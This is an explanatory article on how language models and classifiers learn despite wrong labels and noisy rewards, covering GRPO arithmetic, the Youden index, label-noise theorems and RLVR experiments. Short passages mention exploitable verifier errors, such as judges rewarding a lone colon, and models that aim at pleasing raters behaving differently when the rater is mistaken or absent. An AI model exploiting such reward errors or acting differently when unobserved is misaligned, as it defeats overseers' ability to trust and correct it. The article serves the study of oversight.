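# Why a wrong training signal can still yield right behavior, and what that means for oversight

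## What is a wrong training signal, and how could it still help?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points after training that, in effect, rewarded its answers at random. The score rose by 29.1 points when correct answers earned the rewards.

A training signal marks some of a model's outputs as better than others while the model is learning. It can be a label on a photograph, a person's rating of a reply or a program's check of a sum. These signals are sometimes wrong, because labels contain mistakes, raters get tired and automatic checkers have bugs. Models trained on them often turn out fine anyway, even though on the usual account of machine learning a model learns its behavior from the signal, so a bad signal should produce a bad model. Whether this should reassure the people who supervise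 AI systems depends on why it happens.

### How a model learns from a signal

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, from the text so far. Its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes. Most of the change happens in pretraining, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a stage that lasts weeks or months and exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how one strong base model continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar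 for 2009. A model with further training answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

That further training is called post-training. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies the desired output, called the label, for each input, and each update raises the probability that the model gives to that label. If the label is wrong, the update raises the probability of a wrong output.

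Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model writes its own answers. Each answer is then scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from people, but rarely directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. The raters' mistakes therefore reach the model in training indirectly, along with the reward model's own errors in predicting their preferences.

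Rewards for mathematics and programming can come from a cheaper source. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a verifier. The verifier might be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Some verifiers are language models acting as judges, so a "verifiable" reward is not always strictly verifiable.

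### The arithmetic of a reward

Many of the experiments with wrong rewards use one algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in the original work. The verifier scores every answer. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the answer did compared with the rest of its group:

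advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Some code, including the sample implementation in Lambert, computes the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size, which makes the advantages roughly ±0.87 but does not change their signs.) The update makes the tokens of the first and last answers more probable and those of the middle two less probable. The process then repeats with new questions.

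Because the advantage is relative, a verifier that accepts every answer provides no training signal, since all four rewards equal the mean and all four advantages are zero. A single wrong verdict, however, changes every advantage in the group. Suppose the first and fourth answers are correct but the verifier rejects the fourth. The rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The first answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. The update pushes the correct fourth answer down along with the two wrong ones, and pushes the first up harder than it would have with correct marking.

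The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

### Four ways to be wrong

A verdict is wrong if it rewards a wrong output (a false positive) or withholds the reward from a right one (a false negative). Which verdict is correct depends on what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is sound reasoning and not just the right final answer, then rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

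The pattern of an error matters more than its direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that, given the correct verdict, is independent of both the question and the answer. For example, a teacher who grades quizzes while watching television might sometimes mark a right answer wrong. Even if the teacher fails right answers more often than they pass wrong ones, the errors are random as long as every right answer is equally likely to be failed and every wrong answer is equally likely to be passed.

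A systematic error recurs because it depends on some feature of the question or the answer. For example, a marker whose key reads "0.5" might reject "1/2" every time, as real answer-checking software does. Egashira and colleagues point out that the rate of a systematic error can change during training, while the rate of a random error stays constant, because the model can learn to avoid or produce the feature that triggers the systematic error.

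An error in the training signal is exploitable when it rewards wrong answers for a feature the model can learn to produce. For example, if a lecturer gives full marks to any essay over ten pages, students who find out can get full marks for a bad essay. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language models acting as judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon. They add that the model has to stumble on the trigger often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

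Finally, a signal can be inverted, which means that wrong answers earn rewards more often than right ones do. A true-or-false quiz marked with the two columns of the key swapped is the pure case. The usual measure here is the Youden index, J, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply to RLVR:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. A perfect verifier scores 1 and the swapped key scores −1. A coin flip accepts half of everything, so its J is 0 and it is uninformative. Inversion depends only on the balance of the errors, so a verifier can be both random and inverted. For example, one that gives the wrong verdict 70% of the time, at random, has J = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Because J averages over all the answers, two verifiers with the same J can differ in whether their mistakes cluster around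 something that a model could learn to do.

Shao and colleagues call a reward spurious if it has little, no or negative correlation with correctness. Coin flips and the swapped key are both examples.

### Four routes to a right result

Errors in a training signal can average out. If they don't favor any particular wrong output, the pushes toward wrong outputs largely cancel over many thousands of examples, while the pushes toward right ones accumulate. The model learns roughly the same behavior as it would from a clean signal, but needs more training to do so.

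The errors may also be hard for the model to learn. A rule that covers most of the labels is often easier to learn than the same rule plus a long list of exceptions, and a model that has learned only the rule will answer correctly where the labels are wrong.

A wrong signal can also help when training brings out an ability the model already gained in pretraining. The model then needs to learn little from the signal. Pushing it toward the approach it has practiced most will raise its score, provided that approach is a good one.

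In the last route, the test is misleading and the result is less right than it looks. The model may have seen the test questions or their answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Or it may have started giving answers in the format the grader expects, so its score rises more than its ability does.

These routes differ greatly in how accurate the signal must be. Averaging works only if the signal is right on balance, while training might bring out an existing ability even if the signal carries no information. Several routes can operate in a single training run, and the final score does not show which ones did.

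### Elicitation and steering

Elicitation is training that brings out an ability or tendency the model already has, rather than teaching a new one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate the two by what the model could practically produce before training, given a realistic number of attempts. The limit on attempts is necessary because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text, so it could produce almost anything in principle. Training elicits a capability when it makes reachable behaviors more reliable, and creates one when it brings new behaviors within reach.

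A model's prior is what it tends to do before a given round of training, and it strongly affects what the model does afterward. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Li and Liu show that, in the best possible outcome under such a penalty, the new odds between two answers equal the old odds multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. An answer that starts out nine times less likely than another overtakes it only if d/β exceeds the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. With rewards of 1 and 0, that requires β below about 0.45. Rare behavior can still win, but the rarer it is at the start, the larger its reward advantage or the weaker the penalty must be.

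How much of post-training is elicitation is still disputed. Lambert compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis, from which a good team can extract a lot of speed over a season without replacing it, but thinks this view probably holds only for lighter post-training, not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind the most advanced models. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise afterwards in both cases, so test scores will not settle the question.

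A training signal steers a behavior to the extent that a different signal would have produced a different behavior. One way to test this is to train two copies of a model on the same questions, for the same number of updates, but with different rewards. For example, one copy might be rewarded for short answers and the other for long ones. If their answers end up different in length, the signal steered length. If both copies also become more polite by the same amount, the signal did not steer politeness.

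A reward assigned by coin flip is the limiting case of a wrong training signal. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards bring no information about correctness into the training, and they look for the source of any gain in the starting model and the prompt. Such rewards still change the model's weights, but they cannot favor right answers over wrong ones.

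An exploitable error in the training signal may steer a model very effectively toward the wrong behavior, so steering doesn't guarantee good results. Steering and elicitation can also occur together, since a model may have several latent habits and the signal may determine which of them appears.

### Ability, values and the overseer

A model's values are the dispositions that determine what it aims at across situations, including ones it was not trained on. They are distinct from its abilities, which are what it can do. For example, a bookkeeper who is able to draw up accurate accounts may not keep them accurate when nobody will check them.

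Models with different aims can behave the same way throughout training. A model that aims at true answers and a model that aims at answers the rater will like respond identically to every question where the rater can recognize the truth and likes it. Their answers differ when the rater is mistaken or absent.

One way to interpret the success of wrong training signals is that people can oversee an AI system without being right every time, or even matching the model's knowledge, as long as their errors are of a kind that training can still work despite. If so, the effort that goes into perfecting every label might do more good elsewhere.

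On the other reading, good results can hide how little the signal contributed. If a model would have behaved just as well under a different signal, its good behavior came from its prior, and the overseers have learned nothing about whether their feedback could correct a model with a bad prior. This is most worrying for values, because the overseers may never have seen the kind of behavior that would expose the failure.

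## When do random mistakes in labels cancel out?

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can learn the right answers from labels that are mostly wrong. For each kind of input, the correct label only has to be more common than any other single label.

Suppose that for every correctly labeled picture of a handwritten 7, a training set holds 100 more pictures of 7s with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. About ten of those 100 labels will be right by chance, so about 11 of the 101 labels are right (10.9%), while each of the nine wrong digits gets about 10 (9.9%). Nearly nine in ten labels are wrong, but 7 is still the most common label, by about one percentage point.

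Training can find that lead because of how it scores predictions. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest on average when those probabilities match how often each label occurs. A classifier that matches them perfectly gives 7 a probability of 10.9%, more than any other digit, so its top answer is still 7, although the noise has made it much less confident.

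Random mistakes cancel out only when there are many labels. Among 101 labels, chance typically shifts each digit's count by about three in either direction, which can easily hide the correct digit's lead of one. Among 19,000 labels, the correct digit's expected lead over any other digit is about 190, roughly three times the typical fluctuation in that lead. As a fraction of all labels, the expected lead is 1/(1 + r), where r is the number of random labels per clean one, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows with (1 + r)².

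### A hundred random labels for each clean one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tried this on real images in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They added randomly labeled pictures to a fixed set of correctly labeled ones, trained standard networks with no special handling of the noise, and tested them on clean labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network still got 91% right with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a 101-layer network scored over 85% at a ratio of ten to one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an 18-layer network placed the right class among its top five guesses over 70% of the time at five to one.

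Larger networks were more accurate despite the wrong labels. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached only 40% accuracy on MNIST with 100 random labels for every correct one. This may be surprising, because a larger network can store more wrong labels.

The number of clean labels the networks needed grew slightly faster than linearly with the noise. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 labels to 510,000. The growth in clean labels roughly matches the counting argument above, where total labels must grow with (1 + r)² and the clean ones therefore grow with 1 + r.

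In each update, training averages the changes called for by a batch of examples, 128 in most of Rolnick and colleagues' runs. The changes from random labels roughly cancel within each batch, so noise has an effect like that of using a smaller batch. Consistent with this, larger batches made training more robust to noise. The researchers then simulated an infinitely large batch by computing the average effect of the noise exactly, and accuracy on MNIST no longer fell as noise increased. With perfect averaging, noise shortens each step toward the right answer without changing the step's direction.

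Real mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the wrong answers. A sloppy 7, for example, looks more like a 1 than an 8. In a second experiment, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, Rolnick and colleagues gradually concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, until the most common wrong digit appeared as often as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise and fell only when the two digits were almost equally common. When they are equally common, a model can't tell from the labels which one is right.

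The headline numbers make bad labels look more acceptable than they are. For a given amount of data, clean labels always did better than noisy ones. The researchers also chose the best of several learning rates at each noise level. They point out that one still needs an expert-checked test set, without which nobody could have told the 91% network from a bad one.

### The threshold and its assumptions

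Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved the general rule for symmetric noise, where each label is wrong with the same probability e and all wrong classes are equally likely. This is random error in its purest form. Suppose there are K classes and p is the true probability of some class for a given input. The probability q of seeing that class as the label is then

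q = p × (1 − eK/(K − 1)) + e/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every class, so it cannot change which class comes first. The bracket multiplies every p by the same number, so it preserves the ranking as long as it is positive, and that requires

e < (K − 1)/K

The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. The digits above, with 89.1% of labels wrong, fall just inside it. For two classes the bracket is 1 − 2e, which is the labeler's Youden index, so the condition amounts to J being above zero. (Rewards bring complications of their own, because there the model also writes the answers.)

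The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data. It assumes a consistent classifier, one whose estimates of the label frequencies converge on the real frequencies as data accumulate. Some neural networks are consistent when trained in suitable ways, but the proof does not show how much data is enough. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce consistency in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but accuracy still declined very slowly until the noise approached the threshold.

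How evenly the errors are spread across the wrong classes matters more than the number of classes. If every mislabeled 7 is labeled 1, the limit on the share of wrong labels drops to 50% however many classes there are, because at that rate 7s are labeled 1 as often as 7. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) show in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that the limit depends on how many wrong classes share the errors. If s classes share them equally, the limit is s/(s + 1).

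Uneven noise is also dangerous at much lower rates when the input is ambiguous. Suppose a smudged digit is a 7 with probability 52% and a 1 with probability 48%. If annotators turn 10% of the 7s into 1s and never make the reverse mistake, the labels for such smudges will be 46.8% 7s and 53.2% 1s, so the most common label will be 1 even though 7 is more likely to be correct. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that symmetric noise is the only kind guaranteed to preserve the best answer for every possible problem. Where the true class is never in doubt, they require only that the right label be the most common one for each class at every input, whatever pattern the errors follow.

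### Errors that cluster

This condition is hard to meet at every input, and the overall error rate isn't enough to tell whether the labels meet it. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly across the pictures, they do almost no harm. But suppose they all fall on 7s written with a crossbar, which make up a tenth of the pictures and which the annotators always label as 2s. A perfect learner will then call every crossed 7 a 2, and more data labeled the same way will only make it more certain of that answer.

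Zhu and colleagues proved that for inputs whose most common label is wrong, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can be sure of doing better than a random guess. For other inputs, training as if every label were clean is close to the best possible strategy. So the share of inputs whose most common label is wrong matters far more than the overall share of wrong labels.

Many labels can be wrong even when the correct label is still the most likely one for nearly every image. In one relabeled version of CIFAR-10, people had mislabeled about 40% of the images, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that a wrong label was the most likely label for at most 4% of them. A simple classifier trained on those labels reached 95.7% accuracy.

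Oyen and colleagues searched for the most harmful labeling mistakes, using artificial data in which they knew the true probabilities. Mistakes did the most harm on clear examples deep inside a class, rather than borderline ones, when those examples were all relabeled as the nearest rival class. A cluster of such mistakes creates a new boundary in the wrong place. Error rates of 10% and 20% were enough to lower accuracy significantly. Anyone who tests robustness by flipping labels at random will therefore overestimate it.

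### When memorizing wins

A network can also fail on random errors by memorizing them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. The networks memorized essentially all of the random labels and then scored about 10% on test images, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, one network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Training took only a little longer than with true labels.

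That chance-level score agrees with the theorem, since fully random labels carry no information. The results with partial noise conflict with the theorem. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still learned every label, including the corrupted ones, and test error rose steadily as corruption increased, even well below any threshold.

Part of the explanation is that the two teams added noise differently. Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct examples and added mislabeled ones, and they argue that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. Their main runs also showed the network the same picture many times with conflicting labels, which no network can memorize because no single answer fits them all. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, each image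 kept one label throughout training. This second difference cannot fully explain the results, though, because Rolnick and colleagues got essentially the same accuracy when they repeated a small MNIST experiment with a different picture for each noisy label.

The theorem no longer applies once a network has driven its training error to zero, because the network then reproduces the particular labels it saw instead of estimating how often each label occurs. Each memorized mistake can distort its answers to similar inputs. Networks tend to memorize when they have spare capacity, the dataset is small, each example has one fixed label, and training makes many passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by training only a simple classifier on image features that another network had learned without these labels. The classifier was not flexible enough to store the errors, and its accuracy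 stayed nearly flat as label noise increased, while a large network trained in full on the same labels got steadily worse.

A model can memorize some wrong labels and still learn the general rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct sums even for the mislabeled problems, although it had never seen those sums. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding correctly on new problems. The model seems to have built these exceptions on top of the rule, because its intermediate layers showed traces of the correct sum for these problems before the last layers replaced it with the memorized answer.

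Early stopping, a common remedy for noisy labels, would have avoided the memorized errors entirely at this low noise rate. But networks don't always learn the right labels first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and found that the networks learned the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones. They computed each update from the whole training set instead of small batches, and saw the same reversal when they trained on MNIST this way.

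Liu and Lu also trained networks with 80% of the labels wrong. The task had 113 possible answers, so the threshold was above 99%, and with unlimited data an 80% error rate would have been harmless. But the networks were trained on one label per problem for 200,000 passes, and their answers were badly corrupted. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect. The networks had learned the rule, but memorized noise was interfering with it. This fix required knowing the mathematical form of the right solution, which is seldom available outside arithmetic. A more general method of separating the neurons helped less.

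Nobody can fully explain why networks that can memorize noise generalize so well from real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) interprets Zhang and colleagues' experiment as ruling out one explanation, that training in effect restricts the networks to simple functions. Networks restricted in that way could not have fit the random labels.

### Noise that improves a model

So far we have treated label noise as harmful, though training can sometimes tolerate it. A separate claim is that label noise can improve a model, through a different mechanism.

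Large networks usually have many settings of their weights that fit the training data perfectly. Some are sharp, meaning that a small change in the weights raises the error a lot, and others are flat. Flat ones often do better on new data. Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches, stops at the first perfect fit it reaches, whether sharp or flat, because the error on every example is then zero.

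Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied the effect of adding fresh random noise to the label at every training step. The noise keeps moving the weights even after they fit the data. These movements raise the error more where the loss surface curves sharply than where it is flat, so the weights drift, on average, toward flatter regions. In one small example, a network trained with this noise first fit a handful of points with a needlessly wiggly curve and then slowly straightened it, whereas the wiggles stayed when there was no noise.

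Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis. They proved that training with such noise settles near a point where it can no longer improve

L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B

Here L is the ordinary training loss and R is a penalty on sharpness. The penalty's weight, λ, rises with the learning rate η and the noise variance σ², and falls with the batch size B. Larger batches help wrong labels cancel but also weaken the penalty, which makes it harder to get both effects of noise at once.

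Training with randomly flipped labels has only a modest practical benefit. Damian and colleagues started an image network from two deliberately poor solutions that fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly but scored only 76% and 48% on test images. They then trained from each one with 20% of labels flipped afresh at each step. The first reached the same test accuracy as ordinary training from a normal start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. A developer who had trained normally would therefore have gained little or nothing from flipping labels.

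The helpful noise changes at every step and averages out around the correct label, so whoever adds it must already have the correct labels. The result also does not apply to a dataset that simply contains mistakes. If an annotator mislabels a photograph, the network sees the same wrong label on every pass and can memorize it.

Even training on fixed random labels can help a network learn later. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on randomly labeled images and then on new images with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it. When it helped, the paper's explanation is that the network's weights had aligned with the main directions in which the images vary, so the useful information came from the images rather than the labels.

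### Label noise in language models

Fine-tuning a language model differs from the 2017 experiments in two ways, which have opposite effects on how much random label errors matter. The model starts with a strong prior, so it has less to learn from the labels. But the datasets are often small, so there are fewer examples over which the errors can average out.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports what happened when researchers flipped a share of the labels at random and fine-tuned three models, all of them old and small by now. One task was to decide whether a review was positive or negative. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

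| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With two classes the threshold is 50%, so in theory a model can still learn the right labels at all of these noise levels. But Qwen2 scored close to chance with 40% of labels wrong. Llama-2, the largest of the three models, held up best, though its scores don't fall steadily as noise increases, and no single score is strong evidence. Misspellings and bad grammar in the inputs did far less harm than wrong labels, and scores occasionally rose slightly.

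Those flips were random, and the same work cites an earlier finding that BERT, an older language model, withstands artificial label noise but gets substantially worse when the noise is realistic and depends on the input. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports a similar result for a model fine-tuned to read a message and pick one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. Another language model wrote and labeled the 2,818 training examples. Replacing 10% of the labels at random changed accuracy by −0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7.

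When Khan and Misri instead changed 20% of the labels to the one wrong option that the model was already most likely to confuse with the right one, the drop was 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate. They ran each condition once and did not test whether the harm came from concentrating the errors on one option or from choosing a confusable one. Rolnick and colleagues had found that errors toward confusable classes were, if anything, slightly less harmful than random ones, so concentration is the more likely cause.

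The models trained on noisy labels also became underconfident, as the arithmetic of the ten digits would suggest. With 40% random errors, their average confidence was 24 points below their actual accuracy. Some of that gap may come from the final adjustment of the models' confidence, which also used noisy labels.

The older results still stand for the conditions they tested, and the theorem still holds, but the assumption that those conditions are typical has weakened. Khan and Misri had a second, unrelated language model label their test items, and its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of them. In 33 of those disagreements the model was choosing among named options, and in 16 it picked the confusable option that had done the most damage in training. The disagreements don't prove that the original labels are wrong, but if they are wrong in the same places, their errors are not scattered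 in the way they must be to cancel out. At a rate as low as 3.5% this hardly matters: Khan and Misri estimate a loss of about 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 if they follow the confusable pattern.

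## How much random error in rewards can reinforcement learning absorb?

Reinforcement learning can absorb a lot of random error, provided that a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to earn a reward. Rad and colleagues derived this condition for GRPO. It is equivalent to the verifier's Youden index, J, being above zero, and two-class labels must meet it too. But reinforcement learning only rewards answers that the model writes, whereas a dataset supplies the right label whether or not the model could have produced it. The effect of a verifier's mistakes therefore depends on how often the model is already right.

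### From error rates to learning speed

Take a single question, and let p be the share of the model's answers to it that are wrong. The verifier rejects right answers at a false-negative rate, FN, and accepts wrong answers at a false-positive rate, FP. Right answers then earn an average reward of 1 − FN and wrong answers earn FP, which gives right answers a lead of

J = 1 − FN − FP

This is the Youden index again, since 1 − FN is the true-positive rate.

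When GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, subtracting the group mean lowers every reward equally, so the lead is still J. Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, changes it to

advantage gap = J / σ

If the verifier rewards a share q of all answers, then q = 1 − FN − Jp and the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose the verifier has 20% false negatives and 30% false positives, and half of the model's answers are wrong. J is then 0.5. Right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.3, so the mean reward q is 0.55 and the standard deviation σ is just under 0.5. In a large group, right answers have an average advantage of about +0.5 and wrong ones about −0.5, a gap of about 1.0. With a perfect verifier, the advantages would be +1 and −1, a gap of 2.0, so learning with the noisy verifier starts at about half the speed. These error rates are realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a language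 model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones when checking competition mathematics, which also gives a J of about 0.5.

The update acts on the log-odds of a wrong answer, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each wrong answer the model writes moves the log-odds by its advantage times (1 − p), and each right answer moves them by its advantage times −p. Weighting these by how often each kind of answer occurs gives an average change of −p(1 − p) times the gap. Converting log-odds back into a probability multiplies the change by p(1 − p) once more. With a learning rate of η, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

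dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

J is the only factor on the right that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, the model drifts only by chance, because each group is a small sample of its answers. Rad and colleagues compare the process to natural selection, in which types of above-average fitness spread through a population.

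For any J above zero, the equation leads to the same end point, with no wrong answers left. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. That is right at the start, but their equation implies that the delay grows. Compared with a perfect verifier, the example above takes about 2.3 times as many updates to cut wrong answers from 50% to 10%, and about 4.6 times as many to cut them to 1%. When nearly every answer is right, a perfect verifier gives nearly identical rewards, so σ is small and the few remaining mistakes score far below average relative to σ. False negatives keep σ large, which makes that relative gap smaller.

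### Why the model must already be right sometimes

If every answer is wrong, p(1 − p) is zero and nothing changes, however good the verifier is. Even with a perfect verifier, learning is about 130 times slower when 99% of answers are wrong than when half are. At 99%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer. A perfect verifier gives every answer in those groups a reward of zero, so their advantages are also zero. A verifier with false positives rewards some answers in these groups, but they are all wrong.

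Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can strengthen ways of reasoning that the base model already has but can't reliably add new ones. But their analysis treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so training on easier questions might enable it to answer harder ones correctly for the first time.

Rad and colleagues extended the equation to questions with several right and several wrong approaches. This adds a factor that is always positive, so J still determines the direction of learning. Among the right approaches, the one the model favored at the start eventually displaces the others. Random verifier errors slow this process but don't change which approach remains.

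The derivation assumes that the errors are random, that each update is small, and that training does not penalize moving away from the starting model. If the error rates change during training, the equation still gives the direction at each moment. A later section covers systematic errors.

### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and groups of eight answers. They judged each answer with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs, then flipped verdicts at random to produce the error rates they wanted. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try.

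| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and lost nearly all its ability when it was slightly negative. But the experiment doesn't confirm that noisy and clean training reach the same end point, because scores were still lower at lower J when training stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that 1,410 updates are too few to settle this.

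The model collapsed faster at J = −0.1 than the equation implies, since a J that close to zero should change the model only slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers that exceeded the length limit. The training software gives such answers a reward of zero, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

The two runs with a J of 0.3 also differed, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous, but their equation supports this only while most answers are wrong. When 87% are wrong, as at the start of these runs, the advantage gap in a large group is about 1.6 with false negatives alone and 0.7 with false positives alone. The difference is smaller with groups of eight, because many of them contain no reward at all. When only 10% of answers are wrong,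 the two figures roughly swap, and false negatives slow learning more. So which kind of random error does more harm depends on how often the model is already right.

### Flipping whole groups or single answers

Verifiers with the same J can affect training differently if their mistakes are grouped differently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python problems, with 16 answers per problem and a reward equal to the share of three unit tests that an answer passed. In some runs they flipped the results for all 16 answers to a problem together, and in others they flipped the results for each answer, or each individual test result, separately. They drew new flips every time a problem came up, so mistakes did not carry over from one time to the next.

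Flipping whole groups did little damage at moderate rates. Late in training, Qwen3 8B passed an average of 89.0% of tests with no groups flipped, and stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% flipped. With 30% flipped, it lost 2.0 points. The true losses could be larger, because there were only 90 test problems and three to six runs per setting. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

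Flipping answers or test results separately lowered scores more than flipping whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, flipping whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score by about 1 point, while flipping whole answers lowered it by 3.6 points and flipping single test results lowered it by 4.6. GLM4 9B showed a similar pattern. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but GRPO's arithmetic gives a reason to expect a difference.

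If the rewards in a group are 1, 0, 0, 1, flipping all of them gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. When this happens to 10% of groups, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times what it would be with clean rewards. Flipping each reward separately with 10% probability also gives a J of 0.8, but it increases the spread of rewards within a group, so GRPO divides by a larger σ. With 1-or-0 rewards and a model that gets 10% of answers wrong, the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is 3.3 with a perfect verifier, 2.7 with group flips and 2.1 with separate flips. Separate flips can also create a signal where there should be none. If all 16 answers are right and the verifier rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −3.9. If the whole group were flipped instead, the rewards would still be equal and every advantage would be zero.

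Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had assumed the opposite, arguing that separate flips could only slow training and would barely affect the final result. They therefore tested only flips of whole questions. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second model's estimate of the expected reward. With clean rewards, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. It reached 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, where J is 0.2, but training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

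That result is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen-2.5-7B needed very little information to do well on this test. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to". The score peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model began to repeat its reasoning until it ran out of space. The noisy rewards may therefore have mainly brought out habits the model already had, though the failure at 50% suggests the model did need some signal.

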